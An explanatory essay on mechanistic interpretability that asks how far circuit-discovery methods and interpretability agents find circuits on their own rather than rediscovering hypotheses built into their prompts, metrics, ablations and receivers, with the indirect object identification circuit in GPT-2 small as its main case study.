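# Guided rediscovery and autonomous discovery in interpretability: testing whether a method finds circuits or repeats its designers' hypotheses

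## How circuits are found, and what the experimenter decides in advance

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Developers design the training process, but not the internal workings that result from it. One common approach is to look for circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. *Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes by Yao and Prakash (2024), reports that most researchers studied single features or neurons before 2022. Since then, researchers have published end-to-end circuits for a number of tasks, at first through slow manual work. They often test newer automated methods and AI agents by checking whether they find those same circuits again. How much a success proves depends on what information the experimenters gave the method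 beforehand.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each at a numbered position. For each position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

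Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the stream at the query's position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head attends to, and values determine what information it moves. An MLP layer works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has twelve layers with twelve heads in each. Researchers usually treat a whole head or a whole MLP layer as one component.

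### Patching one sentence

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small has to continue with the indirect object, Mary, rather than the subject, John, who appears twice, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Their main measure was the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

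Their explanation was a circuit of 26 attention heads. They treated the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the influences between them as edges, and defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for this kind of work, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature.

The basic experiment, activation patching, needs a second sentence called the counterfactual prompt, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same as in the Mary-and-John sentence, but the three names are unrelated and there is no obvious answer. The experimenter runs the model on this sentence and stores the output (the activation) of one head at the last position. The experimenter then runs the model on the Mary-and-John sentence, replaces that head's output with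 the stored one, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the logit difference drops, the head was carrying something that the answer depends on *and* that differs between the two sentences. A sweep repeats this for every head, over many pairs of sentences.

The second condition is easy to forget. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch reveals only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Suppose the counterfactual had been "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". All the names change, but the second name is still the repeated one. A head that only signals "the second name occurs twice" would give much the same output on both prompts, so the patch would miss it. The version with Charlie exposes such a head because it removes the repetition. Wang and colleagues gave much the same reason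 for using three-name sentences in ablation, which removes a component's contribution by substituting zero, an average, or a value from another prompt. They used the same kind of sentence for patching, so their prompts already included the idea that repetition matters before any search over heads began.

Plain patching also doesn't show the route by which a head affects the output. Overwriting a head changes everything downstream of it, so a drop in the logit difference could mean that the head acts on the output directly or that it feeds another head that does. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to distinguish these cases, tests one link at a time, from a sender to a receiver. The receiver is a chosen later input, such as the query of a late head at the last position or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

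1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the counterfactual, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its original value, except the sender, which gets its counterfactual value. The MLP layers recompute as normal.
3. Record the value that the receiver would take under these conditions.
4. Run the original sentence one last time with the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

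Freezing the heads blocks every route through an intermediate head but leaves routes through MLP layers open. The experimenter has therefore chosen to count effects that pass through MLPs as "direct". Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Path patching cannot start until the experimenter has chosen a receiver. It then ranks the senders for that receiver only. The IOI circuit was found through a series of such choices, which started at the logits and worked backwards.

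### The workflow, and the step that software took over

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step routine that several teams had followed to find circuits. Researchers first choose a behaviour, write a dataset of prompts that elicits it, and pick a metric, a number that measures how far an intervention has changed the behaviour. They then choose the units of analysis, which may be heads and MLP layers or individual neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. Finally, they patch repeatedly, discarding whatever makes little difference to the metric, until a small subgraph remains. If the result does not satisfy them, they change the dataset or the units and repeat the process.

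Their worked example is the "Greater-Than" task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17. The team that studied this behaviour defined the metric as the probability of later years minus the probability of the rest. They also wrote a second set of sentences that gave the model no reason to avoid any particular ending. Before patching began, the team had already decided that the behaviour was a comparison of numbers and built the metric around it.

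ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, automates the patching, although the paper first describes this step as fully automated and then, in its conclusion, as somewhat short of that. The user still supplies the graph, the task and a threshold for discarding connections. Faster successors divide the work in the same way. EAP-IG, for example, estimates the effects of patches from gradients instead of running each patch, but it still needs matched counterfactual pairs and a target function, as *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) notes when adopting it.

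Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, point out that methods like ACDC need a pre-defined task and do not describe what the parts of the resulting subgraph do. They class defining the task as a concept-based step, because it starts from a category the researchers already have in mind. They also criticize "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers deliberately pick tasks that are simple to define and study, making circuit-finding look easier than it is.

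*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes the whole workflow as "hypothesis-driven" because it assumes that one mechanism implements the task. Standard methods average scores over all prompts in the dataset and return one circuit. If the model handled half the prompts one way and half another, averaging would hide the difference, and the output would still look like a circuit.

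### Supplied choices and the answer they contain

Every experiment needs a measure and some materials, so it is legitimate to choose them in advance. The choices become a problem when the experimenter bases them on a hypothesis and then counts recovery of that hypothesis as a discovery by the method.

The paper on *S^3martCirc* (2026), a circuit-finding method, reports how many nodes of the published IOI circuit the method recovers, and treats the result as making its circuits more credible where no ground truth exists. This is a large step, because earlier researchers had already worked out which prompts to use and how to measure success on IOI. Someone applying the method to an unstudied behaviour has to make those choices without earlier work to rely on. The known answer can also shape the set-up. The validation in *CircuitKIT* runs six algorithms at the level of whole heads, for the stated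 reason that this allows a direct comparison with the published head types. That is sensible, but it also means the algorithms search at the level of detail at which the answer is already known to exist.

A success is weak evidence for a method if a poor method would succeed almost as often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method able to find the circuit unaided passes such a test 95 times in 100, and that a method unable to do so passes 90 times in 100 when given the right prompts, counterfactuals and metric. A pass then multiplies the odds that the method is a good one by only 95/90, or about 1.06, while a failure halves them (5/10). If less help brought the poor method's pass rate down to 10 in 100, a pass would multiply the odds by 9.5. A heavily assisted test can therefore be decent at catching broken methods even though passing it is almost no evidence that a method is good.

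In guided rediscovery, the experimenter sets up a method using choices informed by a known answer, then scores it on recovering that answer. In autonomous discovery, the method makes those choices itself, without having the answer beforehand. These phrases are descriptive labels rather than established technical terms. They mark the two ends of a scale, and most experiments fall somewhere between. Placing an experiment on that scale requires examining each choice individually.

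| Choice | What it can give away when people supply it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | That the model does something separable here, and that a compact mechanism is probably there to find |
| Units of analysis | The grain of the answer: a search over whole heads can only return heads |
| Prompts | Which features of the text matter; in a fixed template, a position such as "second mention of the subject" is already half a role |
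| Counterfactuals | Which difference the mechanism responds to, such as the repetition of a name |
| Receiver | Where to look next, and whether the influence arrives through a query, a key or a value |
| Metric | What counts as the right answer and what counts as its rival |
| Ablation | Which information is background: an average over similar sentences keeps the grammar and removes the names |
| Stopping rule | The size of the circuit, if somebody tuned the threshold on a known one |
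| List of circuit components | The location of the mechanism, so that only its description remains to be found |
| Vocabulary of possible roles | The form of the explanation; with few roles on offer, even a vague description will fit one |

Some of the choices in these rows, such as the metric, matter more than they seem to. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49% on IOI sentences, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens. The logit difference ignores all of these except the subject's name. It therefore reduces an open-ended prediction to a choice between two names, which is also how the published explanation describes the task. The stopping rule can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues chose one group of eight heads in the IOI circuit by keeping those with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they called arbitrary. They reported that the exact selection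 made little difference to the circuit's behaviour, but a later method scored on matching the full list of heads would still gain or lose marks on it.

An experiment can also leave some decisions to the method while tightly constraining others. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to describe what the components of known circuits do. The agent proposed hypotheses, wrote new prompts, designed its own counterfactual pairs and decided when to stop. But it also received 20 task prompts and the list of components in the published circuit, so it didn't have to locate the circuit itself. A second language model then matched each of its descriptions to one of the published roles, of which there were only two for the Greater-Than circuit.

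Further along the scale, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that generates its own prompt sets and looks for internal features (units or directions in the activations that respond to some recognisable property) without starting from a published circuit. Its designers still set statistical separability and semantic coherence as the criteria for a good candidate. Full autonomy in every row would be hard to arrange and is probably unnecessary, but readers need to know which rows people filled in and whether those people already knew the answer.

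### Whether the circuit is real, and whether the method could have found it

Arguments about rediscovery often confuse the question of whether the identified components carry out the behaviour in the model with the question of whether the method could have found them without help. The two questions need different evidence.

The origin of a hypothesis does not matter when the question is whether it is true of the model, since even a lucky guess can be right. Researchers test the hypothesis by intervening on the network and observing the effect. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit, the remainder kept 87% of the model's logit difference, a measure known as faithfulness. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which generates hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which checks an existing one. Confirmatory work requires a hypothesis in advance, so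 it is not a flaw that the experimenter knew what to look for.

Those interventions cannot settle the question about the method, because a circuit can be real even if the method that "recovered" it did little more than follow instructions. The relevant evidence is a record of what the method was given at the start. A method might also work without any help and return something that is not the mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "circuit" for any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task, and such a subgraph could differ from the mechanism the full model uses.

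Scoring a method by its overlap with a published circuit mixes the two questions, because it assumes the circuit is correct and counts agreement with it as skill. Conmy and colleagues, who scored their own algorithm this way, cautioned that their human-made "ground truth" was not fully reliable and probably included unnecessary connections while missing important ones. Haklay and colleagues found an example in the IOI circuit of another model, Pythia-160M. Earlier researchers had labelled one of its heads a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. The team then tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this would have had good evidence, but its answer would have been counted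 as wrong under scoring that rewards agreement with the literature.

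## Receiver positions: how the IOI circuit was traced

Of the things an experimenter can supply, the receiver is the closest to being part of the answer, because an ordered list of receivers is already a rough map of the circuit. Wang and colleagues describe their search in enough detail to show what they knew each time they picked the next receiver.

"Interpretability in the Wild" labels positions by role. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", IO is the position of "Mary", S1 is the first "John", S1+1 is the token after it ("went"), S2 is the second "John", and END is the final "to". The paper writes each head as a layer number and a head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

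| Receiver | Position | Heads with a marked effect | The team's name for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state of the residual stream | END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name mover heads |
| | | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name mover heads |
| Queries of the name mover heads | END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys add the heads in brackets) | S2 | 0.1, 3.0 (0.10) | Duplicate token heads |
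| | | 5.5, 6.9 (5.8, 5.9) | Induction heads |
| Keys of the induction heads | S1+1 | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token heads |

### Four rounds of path patching

The team began with the final residual stream at END, a choice that needed hardly any inference because the task is to predict a name there. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 made the logit difference drop sharply. These heads attended mostly to Mary (0.59 on average, out of a total of 1), and the team guessed that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, because those heads normally lower the logit of the name they attend to.

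If the name movers only copy, something else must make them attend to Mary instead of John. An attention head takes queries, keys and values as input, and Wang and colleagues focused on the queries at END. They set the other two aside because the values seemed to contain little beyond the name itself, and the keys at Mary's position, which come from early in the sentence, probably held little information about the task. This reasoning is sensible, but the team reported no path-patching results for the keys or values.

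Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affected those queries. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers shifted some of their attention from Mary to the first John, so the normal job of the four heads is to steer attention away from the subject. Further experiments separated two signals in their output: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. The resulting logit difference was roughly

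2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. Position mattered more. But the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, and the position they pass on is that of S1. Some earlier head must therefore bring information about S1 to S2, where the S-inhibition heads pick it up through their values.

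This time the team patched all three inputs. Values had the largest effect, and queries had no significant effect. The team found four heads through the values at S2 and sorted them by attention pattern. Two attend from S2 to S1, and the other two attend from S2 to S1+1. They found three more heads through the keys, with less distinct versions of the same patterns. The team then checked that the position signal comes from these two groups. Patching in the heads' output from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in their output from sentences that changed the repeated name but kept its position caused less than 8% of that drop.

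It isn't obvious why a head would attend from S2 to S1+1, since "went" is not a name, but Wang and colleagues recognized the pattern from earlier research on induction heads. When a text contains A B ... A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and usually helps to predict B again. It can find B only because another head has already stored, at B's position, the information that the previous token was A. This led directly to the last receiver, the keys of the induction heads at S1+1. Two heads affected these keys, and on sequences of random tokens the same two had the highest scores in the model for attending to the previous token. Earlier work had also described an induction mechanism that uses queries, so the team tested the induction heads' queries at S2 and found no significant effect.

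These rounds account for 18 of the 26 heads. The other eight came from a check for missed name movers. The team ablated all three name movers together and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Repeating the first round on the ablated model revealed these "backup name mover heads". Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, but others differ, including one that mostly attends to the first "John" and copies that name. The receiver was the same as in the first round, so someone given only a list of receivers would not find these heads without also knowing to ablate the name movers first.

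### An adaptive search and a finished list

There is a good case for calling this discovery, because each receiver depended on the previous result, and different results would have sent the search elsewhere. If the S-inhibition heads had attended to S1, for instance, there would have been little reason to look for senders at S2. Wang and colleagues sum up the circuit as a simple algorithm: find the names, drop any name that repeats, and output the one that is left. The search also found heads that this algorithm doesn't call for, including some that push against the right answer and others that take over when the main heads are removed. People who only wanted to confirm the algorithm could easily have missed both.

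But prior ideas did inform the search. The team chose IOI partly because it admits a neat algorithm, and they chose the last receiver based as much on the literature on induction heads as on the previous round. The companion post *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* adds that attention patterns gave them much of their early intuition. It also reports that their first choice of ablation preserved the fact that *some* name was repeated, so the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to matter little. The team later corrected this, and anyone who works from the published list of receivers benefits from the correction without having to make it themselves.

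An experimenter who gives the same list to a later method is therefore supplying some of Wang and colleagues' conclusions. For example, "the name movers' queries at END" specifies that these heads belong together, that where they attend is what needs explaining, and that END is the token at which to explain it. The method still has to find the senders, but it skips the inference that led Wang and colleagues to look for them.

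A rough count gives an idea of how much a named receiver can give away. One of the IOI templates, "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", comes to 15 tokens. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with three inputs each, so the number of possible receivers of the form "this head's query at this position" is

144 × 3 × 15 = 6,480.

If all 6,480 are equally likely, naming one provides about 12.7 bits of information (log₂ 6,480), as much as the answers to nearly thirteen yes-or-no questions that each halve the list.

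This example gives an upper bound, because many of the candidates are implausible. At the first token, for example, no head has information about the names that come later. Researchers also often test receivers in groups, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers, and the previous round has usually identified the group already. Someone who has just found the name movers therefore has a far shorter list to consider. The output of those heads at END depends on their queries at END and on their keys and values at each of the 15 positions, which makes 31 candidates for the group, or about 5 bits. If positions are ignored, there are three candidates, or 1.6 bits. The value of the hint therefore depends on how much the method has already worked out, and it is greatest when the experimenter supplies the whole list at the start.

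### Searching over positions automatically

Search methods that score every connection in the network can replace some of this inference, because they don't need a named receiver. But most of them combine all token positions, so they lose the distinction between S2 and S1+1 that the IOI tracing depended on.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tried to restore it. They were critical of manual tracing, which they called "prone to human bias" because researchers inferred connections between positions from attention patterns. (This fits the IOI study only in part, since Wang and colleagues used path patching to test the links they suspected.) But they also found a fault in the automatic alternative. Their starting point was edge attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the same kind as EAP-IG:

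g(e) ≈ (z*ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥM

Here u is the sender and v the receiver, zᵤ and z*ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric at the receiver's input, or how fast the metric changes as that input changes. Researchers usually add up these scores over all positions. A connection that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another then gets a total of zero, so it is missed. A connection with a small score at every position can also outrank one with a large score at only one position. On IOI in GPT-2 small, allowing scores to cancel replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while ranking by the same rule on different samples of data changed only 3.9%.

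Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), treats each position separately and adds connections for attention between positions. For a head at a given position, it swaps in the counterfactual version of a single query, key or value, calculates what the head would then write, and multiplies the change by the gradient. It can therefore score a particular head's key at S1+1 alongside all the alternatives. An average IOI prompt in GPT-2 small has about 593,000 connections to score. PEAP then builds the circuit backwards from the logits at the last position, at each step adding the highest-scoring connection that leads into a component already in the circuit. This is quite close to what Wang and colleagues did, except that every component becomes a receiver as soon as it joins the circuit, so nobody has to propose it.

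Positions are hard to compare across sentences because the fourth token of one prompt may be a name and the fourth token of another a comma. PEAP handles this with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. In the Greater-Than task, "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled "Subject" and count as the same position. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages the totals over the examples.

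A schema can also reveal part of the answer. The hand-written one for IOI has separate spans for IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and the last token, the roles Wang and colleagues had already identified. A designer would have little reason to give "went" (S1+1) its own span without already suspecting that something important happens there.

Haklay and colleagues therefore also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas. Claude proposed one schema for each of three groups of five prompts, then merged the three into one. If it could not apply the merged schema properly to at least 80% of the prompts, the pipeline started again. In a variant, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive, and was told to give frequently marked tokens their own spans. The paper's appendix includes one resulting schema, with spans such as "First Person",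 "Conjunction", "Second Person" and "Active Person", for prompts of the form "Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to". The repeated name comes first in these prompts, so the "Conjunction" span is exactly S1+1. Ordinary grammar was enough to isolate this position, although Claude could have read about IOI in training. In their 2026 paper on interpretability agents, Haklay and colleagues showed that GPT-5 can name several of the circuit's heads and their roles from memory.

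The team tested the circuits on IOI, Greater-Than and a gender-bias task, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, though not every task on both models. Their preferred measure was the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave the same top token. Its advantage over scoring by overlap is that it doesn't require a published list of heads. Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position, and on Greater-Than they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections for similar faithfulness. Some of that reduction in size is expected, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each connection at every position.

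Schemas that Claude produced with the mask did about as well as human ones. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in Greater-Than into one span, whereas the human schema and the masked one both separated the first two digits from the last two. The single span made the smaller circuits less faithful. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, the main text reports a slight advantage for the automatic schemas over the human one, but the appendix, which covers all three runs, reports no apparent significant difference. In three runs without the mask on one set of IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, Claude produced valid divisions for 48%, 92% and 89% of the prompts. The main results use the best run for each method.

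The method still makes several assumptions about position. Every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order. IOI sentences can put either Mary or John first, so the team had to split them into two datasets, each with its own schema. One schema could cover both only by putting IO and S1 in the same span, which would mix up the two names that the model has to tell apart. The instructions to Claude also required the last token to have its own span, so END was fixed in advance. Within a span of several tokens, the method sums the scores, so opposite effects can still cancel. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for schemas, and so no direct way to tell whether a given division suits the model or only looks natural to a reader.

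With PEAP, a person no longer has to direct the search to the keys at S1+1. But its IOI test still used the familiar three-name counterfactuals and logit difference, and kept only prompts the model completes correctly.

### Replaying the search with the original receivers

Suppose an experimenter gives a new method or an AI agent the four receivers in the table and their positions, and asks it to rank the senders for each. If it returned the published heads, that would be useful, because it would show that the method implements path patching correctly and, if the prompts were new, that the measured effects are stable. Luck would be an unlikely explanation, since only the 72 heads in layers 0 to 5 can feed the induction heads, and a random guess at the two previous token heads would be right once in 2,556 tries. But any correct implementation of path patching should find that pair, because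 the receiver, the prompts and the metric together largely determine the ranking. A failure would point either to a fault in the method or to a fragile original result.

The replay cannot show that the method would, on its own, have examined the name movers' queries, moved from END to S2, or ablated the name movers to see what replaced them. At each of these steps, Wang and colleagues had to interpret a result before they could continue.

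A method that follows the original tracing steps also repeats their omissions, so its result cannot show that the circuit is complete. None of the receivers in the table is an MLP layer, yet when Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model now preferred the wrong name. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. With the worst sets removed, the logit differences of the two were 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. In a comment under the companion post, one of the team describes a later test with causal scrubbing, a technique that replaces whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference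 on average, and 22% when the test allowed only direct interactions between the heads inside the circuit, though results varied widely between inputs. The reported number of heads in the circuit also differs, from 28 in the abstract on the ICLR conference website to 26 in the version with the full experiments.

The replay would be much more informative if the experimenter supplied only the final residual stream at END, which the task more or less determines, and left the method to choose and justify every later receiver. If the experimenter must supply a list of receivers, it could include some for which the original team found no significant effect, such as the queries of the S-inhibition heads or those of the induction heads at S2. A method that reports important senders for these as readily as for the real receivers has a flaw that the ordinary replay would not reveal.

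## Metrics, ablations and prompts: how far they determine the circuit

By choosing a receiver, the experimenter decides where to look for an effect. Whether a component shows one also depends on the output metric, the activations that replace the removed ones, and the prompts. Each of these choices can change which heads end up in the circuit, even though none of them specifies a head.

### Three metrics applied to one change

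A model converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If token j has logit zⱼ, its probability is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Most circuit research uses one of three metrics built from these quantities. For the sentence about Mary and John, they are:

- logit difference: LD = z(Mary) − z(John)
- probability difference: PD = p(Mary) − p(John)
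- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: KL = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ), where p is the full model's distribution and q is the distribution after the intervention

The Greater-Than metric is a PD of this kind, with many right and wrong answers instead of two names. KL is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. KL doesn't require the experimenter to say which answer is right.

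Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and removing some component changes the logits like this:

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| John | 2 | −1 | 0.117 | 0.090 |
| store | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.245 |

The component had been adding 3 to the logit of each name, so removing it leaves the logit difference at 2. The probability difference falls from 0.750 to 0.575, and the KL divergence is 0.217 nats. The logit difference therefore does not detect a component that makes any name likely, even though the model without it gives "store" a probability of almost one in four.

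Zhang and Nanda (2023) argue in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that a head that raises the logits of all names may be important but isn't part of the IOI circuit, so a good metric should leave it out. That is reasonable if the task is to choose between two names, but explaining why GPT-2 small predicts a name at all would require a different metric.

Probability can also miss heads that push against the correct answer, as Zhang and Nanda found by patching in the opposite direction from the examples so far. They ran GPT-2 small on a counterfactual prompt, restored one head's activation from the original prompt, and measured how far this restored the original answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Their counterfactual replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which made John the right answer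 and left Mary, the original answer, with an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a head could therefore lower Mary's probability by at most 0.03. Restoring 11.10, one of the two negative name mover heads, lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 needed for detection. The logit difference did detect this head, since logits can keep falling when a probability is already close to zero. With a counterfactual made of three unrelated names, Mary's probability dropped to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both negative heads.

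### What an ablation removes

The three usual replacements for a removed activation are zeros (zero ablation), an average over a set of prompts (mean ablation) and the value from one other prompt (resampling). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, stress that mean ablation and resampling delete only the information that varies between prompts. They leave in place whatever the prompts share, such as the grammar of a template. Zero ablation deletes everything, but it can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

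Zero ablation of the component that adds 3 to the logit of every name removes the 3 and produces the change in the table. But if the component adds 3 on all sentences of this type, including those with three unrelated names, mean ablation replaces the 3 with an average of 3, and resampling replaces it with another 3. The output then stays the same, and even KL divergence does not detect the component. The choice of metric matters here only if the ablation changes the component's output. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that decision as given.

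They showed the same dependence in a model whose algorithm is known exactly. Tracr, a research tool, compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model reports at each position what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its attention heads uses its direct connection from the input only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the same connection look essential.

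Conmy and colleagues had tested three automated methods on this model. The methods searched by resampling or an approximation to it, but were scored against the circuit that zero ablation requires. Their scores therefore fell for omitting a connection that had no effect under the ablation they used. Miller and colleagues rescored the methods against the circuit that resampling requires, after adapting two of them to work on connections instead of whole nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. A sound method can therefore seem to fail at rediscovering a known circuit when the search and the reference circuit use different ablations.

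### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues also took the published IOI circuit, left it unchanged, and recomputed its faithfulness:

faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

The original 87% figure came from mean-ablating whole heads, treating each token position separately and averaging over about seven three-name sentences per template. Ablating individual connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. Resampling instead of using means lowered it, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured Mary more strongly than the full model did, while others scored below zero, meaning it favoured John. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

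The score also depended on smaller details. It rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it was higher for sentences that mention the subject first. It also changed with whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower result on their circuit. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

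The wide range of scores doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong, since all the scores were for the same circuit. But researchers use such scores to decide what to keep in a circuit, and Miller and colleagues suggest that the IOI team might have included different connections under other settings. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same settings. Scoring a later method against several published circuits therefore means using several definitions of a correct answer.

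### Different counterfactuals find different heads

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of ablation. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of making a counterfactual for IOI, over 500 prompts. They either replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the swap described above, or kept the words and added random noise to the model's internal encoding of the second "John". With probability as the metric, the swap revealed three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate token heads they looked for. Noise revealed two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head.

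Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On ordinary IOI sentences, the name mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. With noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise. With noise, head 0.10 even appeared harmful, although the published circuit includes it because it helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps where possible, though they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

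Which words they changed also mattered. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, whereas corrupting the first two names revealed all three with almost every combination of methods. Their explanation is that changing the second "John" affects which of the two names is the answer, while changing the names themselves shows where the model processes them. Every head that the swaps revealed belonged to the published circuit, but they missed many of the circuit's other heads. An experimenter who knows about name movers can pick the counterfactual that exposes them, while someone who doesn't would have to try several and decide how to combine the results.

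### How much the circuit changes with the sample

A circuit depends on the particular prompts in the dataset, even when the metric, the ablation and the type of prompt are fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), which began as a 2025 workshop paper on EAP-IG, measured this dependence. It treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a margin of error, like an average in an opinion poll.

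They used three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the noun, for example). The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of the latter trained to follow instructions. For each combination, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the whole discovery procedure on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index:

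J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in at least one)

The average over all models and tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this score would share about 72% of their connections. The Llama circuits varied more than those from GPT-2 small. Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets, averaging 0.790, and across paraphrased prompts, averaging 0.799, though the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement. Redrawing the old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did, perhaps partly because a bootstrap sample typically contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with repeats making up the rest.

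Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect, so a connection can matter much more for one prompt than for another. With gradient-based estimates instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

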